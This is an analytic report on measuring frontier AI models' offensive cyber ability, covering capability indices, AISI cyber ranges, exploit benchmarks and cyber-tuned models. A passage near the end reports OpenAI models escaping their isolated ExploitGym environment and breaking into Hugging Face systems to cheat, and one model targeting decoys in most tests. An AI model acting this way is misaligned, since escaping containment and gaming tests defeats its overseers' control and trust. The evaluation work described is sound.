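These figures surprised people who had seen the two models tie on security tests. In May, Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* called the models "clearly tied on all evaluations". AISI's range results at the time slightly favoured Mythos Preview, 3 to 2, and no model had completed its harder range, Cooling Tower.

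The explanation is that testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. Some had used an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during development), which Epoch AI found to be very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version that Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing participants on 7 April was much stronger, and Epoch AI's figure of 7 months applies to that version. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The comparison had also suffered because both models were already near the maximum score on some tests.

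An evaluator who tests an early checkpoint and relies on the result for the released model can therefore miss a large difference in cyber skill. The index doesn't show whether general capability rose as much between the two checkpoints, because Epoch AI lists the early one as having a Cyber-ECI but no general ECI.

### Ahead of its own general score

A model is unusually good at cyber for its general capability only if it is further ahead of the cyber trend than of the general trend. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the cyber trend, but if it had also been 7 months ahead of the general trend, its general score would have predicted its cyber performance exactly. Because Epoch AI scales the two indices to rise at the same pace, the cyber lead minus the general lead roughly measures how far a model's cyber score exceeds its general score.

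GPT-5.5 has a general capability score of 158.7 in Epoch AI's September table. The general trend was at 160.1 on the day GPT-5.5 was released, so the model was about a month behind trend. On cyber it was three months ahead of trend, a difference of about four months.

Mythos Preview has no general score in that table, but its score can be estimated from that of Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5. R&D World (2026) compared the models' general benchmark results, and Mythos Preview scored very close to Mythos 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Mythos Preview scored 56.8 without tools and 64.7 with tools, and Mythos 5 scored 59.0 and 64.5. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use, Mythos Preview scored 85.4 and Mythos 5 scored 85.0. If Mythos Preview's general score was also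 about 162.5, the model was roughly two and a half months ahead of the general trend on 7 April.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 7 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 |
| General ECI | 162.5 (borrowed from Fable 5) | 158.7 |
| General trend on that date | 159.5 | 160.1 |
| Position against the general trend | 2.5 months ahead | 1.2 months behind |
| Position against the cyber trend | 7 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
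| Cyber surplus over own general score | about 4.5 months | about 4 months |

On these figures, both models are about four months more advanced in cyber than their general scores predict. The general scores still account for nearly all of the difference between the models. Mythos Preview is ahead of GPT-5.5 by a little over three months in general capability and about three and a half months in cyber. An evaluator who relied on general scores would have ranked the two correctly but underestimated how dangerous each of them was.

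This calculation is rough. If the errors in the general and cyber figures are independent, the 90% range for GPT-5.5's surplus is about one to seven months. The range for Mythos Preview starts at about zero, even before allowing for the borrowed score. General scores also change as new results arrive. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's table gave Fable 5 a score of 161.0, which would add more than a month to Mythos Preview's surplus. The general trend line also includes models released in April and June 2026, which pull it towards them. Fitting the line only to the leading models up to March would reduce each surplus by a little under a month.

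A surplus of four months, or about 5 points on the index, is large enough to matter in a test. If a model's general score predicts 50% on a benchmark, 5 more points would raise the prediction to 60% with WeirdML's slope and 74% with ARC-AGI's.

### Growth rates for cyber and software

The Cyber-ECI can't show whether cyber ability is growing faster than general capability, because it is scaled so that both rise at the same overall pace. Comparing their growth requires a measure with its own unit, such as a time horizon. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in its suite of short cyber tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task.

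In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. It later revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software engineering. AISI calculates from METR's results that the software horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included.

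Cyber and software ability improved at similar rates over the period as a whole, as one would expect if general progress drives both. But software engineering is only part of general capability, and the part most similar to hacking. The similar rates are therefore weaker evidence of a link between cyber ability and general capability than they first appear.

Individual models can also lie far above or below one trend even when the two trends rise at similar rates for years. For example, a model 7 months ahead of a trend in which task length doubles every 4.7 months can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the trend predicts.

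Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks in AISI's suite that take an expert eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, so the suite is too easy to show how much further either model could go. The software trend barely moved when AISI added Mythos Preview, but this is weak evidence that software skill made no comparable leap, because one extra model seldom changes a fitted rate by much. The estimates are also less precise than their decimal places imply, since leaving out a single model can move AISI's estimate of 4.7 months to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0.

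### Models with similar general scores

A more direct test is to compare models with nearly the same general score. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are the best pair. Opus 5 has a general ECI of 161.6 in Epoch AI's September table, and Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5, has 162.5. Opus 5 and Fable 5 were released less than seven weeks apart. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had nearly equal discovery rates on the OSS-Fuzz test, as their general scores predict. But Mythos 5 produced 13 working exploits and Opus 5 produced 4, a gap that the general scores do not predict.

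A difference of 0.9 points in general capability can't easily explain why Mythos 5 produced more than three times as many exploits as Opus 5. When successes are rare, the formula makes the ratio between two models' success rates roughly e^(α × the difference in C), so even with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's, Mythos 5 should have produced only about 20% more. The 90% interval on each general score is about six points wide, so the true difference in general capability could be several times larger. Still, as far as such small counts can show, the general score predicted discovery well and exploit development badly. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 on offensive tasks, and if the contingent explanation is right, the general score should predict badly in such a case.

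Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appears to be weaker at cyber tasks than its general capability score would predict. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of the model's cyber capability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The previous best open-weight model had scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage, running code of its own choice, on any of the flaws, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20.

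Kimi K3 also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so refusals do not explain why Kimi K3 did worse.

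The joint assessment covers only cyber, but Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 a general score of 157.3, which is 5 points below Fable 5, or a little over four months of progress. If the strongest closed models in the assessment were at about Fable 5's level, and success rose with the general score as it does on WeirdML and ARC-AGI, Kimi K3 should have achieved code execution on between 10 and 16 of the 41 flaws, but it achieved none. Success at the final stage of an exploit may rise much more steeply with the general score than results on either benchmark do, in which case a 5-point gap could take a model from twenty successes to almost none. An evaluator would have to run the cyber test to find out, because the general score doesn't show how steep that rise is.

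Kimi K3's general score may also be too high. Epoch AI warns that developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, Kimi K3 might be a weaker general model with ordinary cyber skill for its level. Its cyber performance also looks much less unusual when compared with that of GPT-5.5, whose general score is only 1.3 points higher. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a range of the same length, in three of ten attempts, and the difference between that and Kimi K3's one success in ten could easily be luck.

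## What dedicated cyber tests measure

A general capability score is least informative about the last stages of an attack, and evaluators have built tests that reach later and later stages. AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat, then moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and later to simulated attacks on whole networks. Other evaluators have added tests that require a model to find flaws in real code or turn a known flaw into an attack. The tests differ in how much help the model gets and what it has to produce, so the same model can score close to 100% on one and close to zero on another.

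### Questions and puzzles

In a knowledge test, the model answers security questions, usually multiple-choice. Such a test adds little to a general benchmark, since many general benchmarks also reward recall. It is also a poor predictor of how well a model performs security tasks. In Meta's comparison of four open models, the one with the most security knowledge solved the fewest capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs).

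CTFs test action directly. A model succeeds by submitting the hidden string, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attack. Much of the skill lies in working out what a program does wrong, which an ordinary programming benchmark would miss because it tells the model what the program should do. AISI sorts its CTFs into four difficulty levels. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on these tasks 73% of the time.

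OpenAI's scores rose even faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. These percentages aren't comparable with AISI's, which are average success rates for a single attempt. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports "pass@12", which credits a model with a task if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task one time in five would score 20% by AISI's method and about 93% by OpenAI's (1 − 0.8¹²). OpenAI's method is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and AISI's when the attacker gets only one chance.

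*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI stopped relying on public CTFs because they are too simple and unrealistic to test advanced systems and seldom include the monitoring a real defender would have.

### Finding flaws nobody has described

In a discovery test, the model receives a program and its source code, and succeeds if it reports a real flaw. CyberGym isn't quite a discovery test, because the model gets a description of the flaw in advance. Software repair benchmarks have the same limitation, since someone has already noticed the problem.

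Anthropic's hunts for zero-days come closer. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. They then had a separate copy of the model search each file, starting with the highest-rated. For flaws that corrupt memory, a tool called AddressSanitizer detects the invalid memory access as the program runs, so false reports are rare. When the team sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them proved real.

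A hunt like this can't be scored as a percentage, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in a program. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, which found the 27-year-old bug and several dozen other issues. To learn how much of that was due to the new model, someone would have to repeat the thousand runs with an older model.

In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, though it said Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test was perhaps the closest. It instead used public records to count the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after the Glasswing partners got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits for the model, so the partners were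 searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

Results from curl, a widely used data-transfer library, support this suspicion. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI code scanners on it before Mythos Preview was tried. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four that were not real, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding issues than the earlier tools. However, curl is one of the most heavily audited codebases, and if it had only one flaw left to find, this test could not have distinguished a good bug-finder from an excellent one.

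Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It sees the improvement mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are severe. Anthropic's own check supports the point about severity. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

### From a crash to control

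A crash is only the first step in developing an exploit. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source repositories and grades the worst crash each run produces. The grades range from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, a complete hijack of control flow, where the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next.

Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data gets into a program. Opus 4.6 produced a tier 1 crash in 150 to 175 cases and a tier 2 crash about 100 times, but reached tier 3 only once and never reached tier 5. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten hijacks at tier 5, all in fully patched software. It caused two to four times as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6, depending on whether that model's two lower counts overlap. A test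 that counted only crashes would have shown this increase but missed the hijacks.

Anthropic needed outside benchmarks to support its own measurements. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when the company announced it. Two suitable ones appeared within weeks, and Anthropic worked with the researchers behind both.

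*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes the first. It uses the 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, on which Kimi K3 later fell short. The model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. It has 300 turns, each with a round of thinking and one use of a tool. V8's normal defences stay on. The most important is a sandbox that isolates the memory holding a web page's objects, so that a bug there does not expose the rest of the program.

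The test divides success into 16 steps, grouped into five tiers. Tier 1 is the highest, the reverse of Anthropic's numbering. Each step requires proof that the grading software can check. To get credit for reading memory outside the sandbox, for example, a model must submit a function that does so. The grader puts a random secret at an address outside the sandbox, calls the function with that address and checks whether it returns the secret. It repeats the check with the memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by hard-coding an answer.

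All eight public models routinely reached the flawed code and could trigger crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox and took control of the program's next instruction, and it did so on one bug. Mythos Preview went further, running code of its own choice on 18 of the 41 bugs. Cheng and colleagues report 21 because they include successes from a second version of the test, in which the software prompts a model that stops too early or is about to run out of turns. GPT-5.5 had tied with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview on AISI's expert CTFs, so those results showed little sign of a gap this wide.

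In at least one case, Mythos Preview is unlikely to have been repeating an exploit from its training data. Public exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the plan of attack Mythos Preview used, and both had dismissed it as too complex. But ExploitBench covers a single piece of software, and a model that beats it has taken over roughly one browser tab, not the whole computer. Since the model starts with the patch, the result also doesn't show whether it could have found the flaw.

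*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, with 898 past vulnerabilities. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, but normally no patch. Within two hours, it must run code with privileges it shouldn't have and use them to fetch a hidden string. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw. The researchers can switch standard defences on or off, and the table counts successes with them off.

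| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Standard defences cut the success rates substantially, but not to zero. Opus 4.7 solved half as many tasks as Opus 4.6, although it is the later model. With two hours available, it spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, while Opus 4.6 spent 67. Its low score probably reflects how soon it stopped as much as what it could do.

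The two-hour limit also affects the top of the table. Mythos Preview used 102 minutes on average, so many of its attempts must have run out of time. Lee and Brumley object to such limits because a model can lose just because it runs on a slow service, so they count turns instead. Counting turns also favours some models, namely those that get more done in each turn.

### Bugs too recent to remember

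Both benchmarks use published flaws, which a model may simply remember. By September 2026, OpenAI's new general model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100% on ExploitBench, less than four months after the benchmark's release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that test material might have leaked into the training data (contamination), so it built an internal version of the benchmark from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August.

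Anaconda, a software vendor, reports that Astra succeeded on roughly 39% of the new set within about 75,000 output tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol needed nearly twice as many tokens to reach 11%. Because both models were tested on the same recent bugs, this comparison is good evidence that Astra is better at exploitation.

The drop from 100% to 39% is harder to interpret. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* treats it as a measure of how far the old test had been exhausted. Some of the drop may be due to memory, but the new bugs may also be harder. Epoch AI describes the original 41 bugs as known or strongly suspected to allow an attacker to run code. OpenAI describes the new 20 only as high-severity, and a severe flaw does not always lead to a working exploit. The two percentages may also measure different things, since ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate steps and the new figure is a rate of full code execution.

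During this test of exploit development, Astra also did vulnerability discovery, finding two zero-days and using them as part of an attack. Under ExploitGym's rules, an attack that relied on such flaws instead of the assigned one would not have counted.

Anthropic's SCONE-bench, a test on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), deals with contamination in a similar way. The model has to find a flaw in a contract and steal the money in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues limited the updated version to 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview broke into all of them and took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model. The dollar figure exaggerates the difference in skill, because one or two contracts that hold a lot of money can account for most of it. Mythos Preview's perfect score, with eight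 attempts allowed at each contract, also leaves no room to measure a better model.

### Attacks on a whole network

In a cyber range, the model is given a goal and a foothold in a simulated network, and must find its own way from machine to machine. AISI's The Last Ones, the 32-step attack described earlier, ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists what the model must do to get there, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering unfamiliar programs. It groups the steps into nine milestones and gives a model up to 100 million tokens. Programming benchmarks can also be long, but they seldom require a model to decide which of many machines to attack next, or to notice that a password from one machine works on another.

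The range measures partial progress, which is useful when few models finish. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on systems that run industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this does not necessarily show the model is weak at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck earlier, on the ordinary office computers.

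The higher figures that AISI published in May, six of ten for The Last Ones and three of ten for Cooling Tower, are for the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The counts are also so small that, if two models were equally good, the second would still beat the first by a margin at least as large as six to three nearly one time in five. The improvement on Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation.

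Other mismatches between AISI's figures have no such explanation. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in two of ten attempts according to gentic.news's report on AISI's first evaluation, and in three of ten according to the May post. Mythos Preview's score on expert CTFs was 73% in April and 68.6% in the later comparison with GPT-5.5. One extra success in ten attempts could easily be chance, and AISI averages only five runs per CTF, so neither difference should change anyone's view of the models.

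Irregular runs a similar test, CyScenarioBench, and counts only attacks that a model completes from start to finish. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores reported by different developers are comparable. Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. Irregular later reported 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* explains that Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones mainly in having stronger security controls and no planted route through the network. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest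 cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the work took five months and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

The network belongs to a fictional company with separate corporate, management and research domains. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts with a computer that has standard attack tools and a network connection but no login details. It succeeds if it recovers the stored password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's main administrator. The testers told the model only the goal.

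GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses about unfamiliar services, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

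A misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. They could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, which let them reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. The result is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they could get in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, though it presumably had the same advantage.

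The range also had no person or AI system watching for intruders or responding to them, though individual machines had automatic protection. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

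The measured gap between two models can vary greatly from test to test. GPT-6 Astra scored roughly twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on CyScenarioBench, while on the Zero Energy range GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and Astra succeeded in every completed run. Because Zero Energy counts only finished attacks, this jump, like the one in finished exploits, may reflect a steady gain in reliability. The range doesn't measure how far Astra exceeds the ability needed to finish the attack, or how far GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of it.

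### Real, hardened software

The most realistic tests use current software with its defences on instead of a simulation. Security experts direct the model's work, and the model succeeds if it produces a working attack. OpenAI's experts tested Astra this way on a hardened browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

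This is close to what a capable attacker would want, and OpenAI relied on it in deciding that Astra had reached the highest cyber risk level in its framework. No benchmark would have shown whether the defences of those products held. As a measurement, though, it has serious gaps, because it gives no success rate and outsiders can't repeat it or tell how much the experts contributed.

FrontierCyber is Irregular's attempt to score models on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, including 63% of those Irregular graded easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, so its scores rose slightly with the graded difficulty. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite". Irregular's grades evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for these models, so the zero scores on the Elite challenges are weak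 evidence that those challenges will remain unsolved for long.

### More than one ability

These results don't fit a single ability called "cyber". Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploit development, but its advantage in discovery is uncertain. Its high Cyber-ECI doesn't resolve that uncertainty, because the score is based mostly on exploit tests.

Exploit development may itself involve several separate skills. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting ordinary programs and V8, but GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and Mythos Preview only 12. Chance could explain that gap, so this is only weak evidence. On ExploitBench, the weaker models' progress depended heavily on the type of bug. Several of them got partway with flaws in WebAssembly, a format for running fast programs in a browser, but none made comparable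 progress with flaws in the part of V8 that compiles code as it runs. Mythos Preview's results differed little between the two types.

Few tests measure defence. Of the roughly fifteen suites that Epoch AI gathered, only Microsoft's CTI-REALM does so explicitly. The model receives reports on how attackers behave, writes rules to detect that behaviour in system logs, and is scored on how well the rules work. A model could do poorly at this and still be able to break into networks, or do well and be unable to.

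The shortage may be partly because defence is harder to grade. A stolen string proves that an attack worked, but a good defence has to stop many attacks, including ones the tester hasn't thought of, without disrupting normal use. AISI took a more practical approach, spending two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own cloud platform. They found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise was useful to AISI, but it didn't produce a score that can be compared with attack benchmark results.

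This imbalance matters for release decisions. A developer can cite precise figures for what a model offers attackers, but the evidence that it helps defenders is mostly testimonials from companies that used it.

### What distorts a score

AISI's suite of short tasks is almost too easy to measure the best models. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep the results measurable. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at one of the six longest tasks under the limit but solved it every time without one. Its score under the limit therefore understates what it could do for an attacker willing to let it run longer.

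More tokens also helped on the ranges. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, so AISI expects it would have done better with more. A developer's report that a model failed a range therefore shows only that it failed within the token budget used.

Flawed tasks distort scores in both directions. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the right bug, so a perfect model would score roughly 95%. The problem is much larger in ExploitGym, because the researchers included flaws without knowing whether anyone could exploit them. They told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of these flaws allow an attacker to run code with defences off. If 65% of the tasks are feasible, Mythos Preview's raw score of 17% means it solved 27% of the feasible tasks, and the 42.4% that noze gives for Astra is about two-thirds of the maximum.

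Models can also succeed in ways the tester didn't intend. Mythos Preview captured the hidden string in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but in 69 of them it did so without using the assigned flaw. These count as failures on a benchmark, but someone worried about attacks would count them as successes, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they obtained information that helped them cheat. OpenAI later built a version of the test with decoy targets around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A high score from a model that behaves like GPT-5.6 Sol therefore needs checking before anyone treats it as a measure of exploit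 development, though the cheating itself took considerable hacking skill.

### From capability to added risk

Even a valid score doesn't measure danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evaluators should measure marginal risk, meaning how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools that actor already has. Carter Musheno, who wrote the paper, compares the actor's skills and resources to a ladder, and the point at which the harm becomes feasible to a gate at some height. A model adds rungs to the ladder, and how much they matter depends on the actor.

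An evaluator who followed this advice would specify the harm and the actor, then identify the obstacle the model removes and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or expertise. The evaluator would also record which obstacles remain and whether the same ability helps defenders.

Zero Energy shows how much this adds to a success rate. A state intelligence service already employs people who can take over a company's network, so the model mainly saves it time. A criminal gang that can buy stolen access but has no experts on Windows networks gains far more, because it could replace the missing expertise for a few hundred dollars. Both would still have to get past the model's safeguards and any security team on watch, and the test included neither. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which matters most in the gang's case.

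techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* summarises the NCSC's annual review for 2026, which draws on 337 incidents. Most of the successful attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and none of the AI use that the NCSC observed made a new class of attack possible. The marginal risk could still be large, because the NCSC expects AI mainly to make existing kinds of attack faster and more numerous, and ten times as many ordinary break-ins would do great harm even without new techniques. The incidents also predate wide access to models that can solve Zero Energy.

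Researchers could measure a model's effect directly by giving comparable groups of people the same target, with and without the model, and comparing how far they get. CSIS describes a similar trial in biology, in which 153 people attempted laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 frontier models. The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the several stages. Their good scores on written biology tests had not shown this.

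## Cyber-tuned models and cyber agents compared with general models

Developers can specialise a general model for cyber work in two ways. They can make a cyber-tuned model by training the general model further on security work, usually also teaching it to refuse fewer requests. Or they can make a cyber agent by leaving the model unchanged and building a scaffold around it, with debuggers, instructions for finding flaws and a stage that checks each finding. If either kind of system can do much more than the general model it was built from, evaluators who test only the general model will underestimate the danger.

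### How a score can rise without new ability

Benchmarks count a refusal as a failure. If a model could solve 60 of 100 tasks but refuses 30, regardless of whether it could solve them, it will score about 42. Training that only stops the refusals will raise the score to 60 without improving the model's security skills. Customers will notice the difference, but anyone who had found a way around the original model's refusals could already get the same help.

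A scaffold can raise a score by letting the model try again. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gives results for SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out the logic of a compiled program without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Evidently it kept failing at the same tasks, so the retries helped only with tasks it could already solve some of the time. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt, well above Sol's score with four.

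Looser limits have a similar effect. On OpenAI's set of 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol scored 5.5% when the test stopped it after 300 turns. The same model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

Gains from more attempts or more time still matter for risk, because an attacker can also retry and wait. But to measure what tuning or a scaffold adds, an evaluator needs to hold refusals, attempts and time constant, and published comparisons rarely do so.

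### OpenAI's and Google's cyber models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cyber model of the year, on 5 November 2026. It followed GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) dates to April, June and August. OpenAI built GPT-5.5-Cyber on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Cyber on GPT-6 Astra, so each of these three can be compared with a general model. The cyber models' users are security professionals whom OpenAI has approved.

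To restrict access to its models' cyber skills, OpenAI uses separate classifiers to screen requests and trains the models to refuse some of them. The Daybreak Blue access tier removes the classifiers for vetted defenders but keeps the trained refusals. The cyber-tuned models, which are in the Daybreak Red tier, have also been trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much trained refusals matter. The company wrote a set of requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits, and measured the share each model completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% in its normal configuration and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. One request asked for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, but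 GPT-5.5-Cyber and both configurations of Sol refused. If only the outer layer of safeguards is off, a model described as having its "safeguards off" may therefore still refuse nearly everything an attacker would ask for.

Google has used specialisation partly to cut costs. Its Gemini Flash Cyber models belong to its small, fast Flash line, and Shao says Google earlier emphasised a lightweight, low-cost model for scanning large codebases repeatedly. Low cost matters because a company may want to rescan its code after every change. For harder work, Google now gives vetted defenders its strongest general model, Gemini 4 Argon, with only the cyber guardrails removed, whereas OpenAI also trains its own model for extra cyber skill.

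### The comparison on ExploitGym

ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model turns a known flaw into a working attack, appears to allow a simple comparison of tuned and general models. OpenAI's launch post gives 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* gives 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. Tuning added 1.8 points to Sol and 6.1 points to Astra, while the step from Sol to Astra added 12.1. On these numbers, a security team using Sol would have gained more by waiting for Astra than by switching to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier.

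The 1.8-point gain may be due to chance. If OpenAI's version of the benchmark has the original 898 tasks, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time, but by 6.1 points or more only about 1% of the time.

Results from June suggest the opposite. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. Tuning therefore added 13.6 points, more than the gain from Sol to Astra. It added less on two other security benchmarks, raising the score from 81.8% to 85.6% on CyberGym and from 63.1% to 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro.

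The June ExploitGym scores aren't directly comparable with the later ones. In August, OpenAI moved to a new internal version of ExploitGym, with stronger isolation and monitoring, and reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on it. If GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1% comes from that version, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored below 32.1% there, at least seven points lower than its June result. Test settings had already affected scores before August. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of the tasks under the original two-hour limit, about half the share OpenAI reported for it in June.

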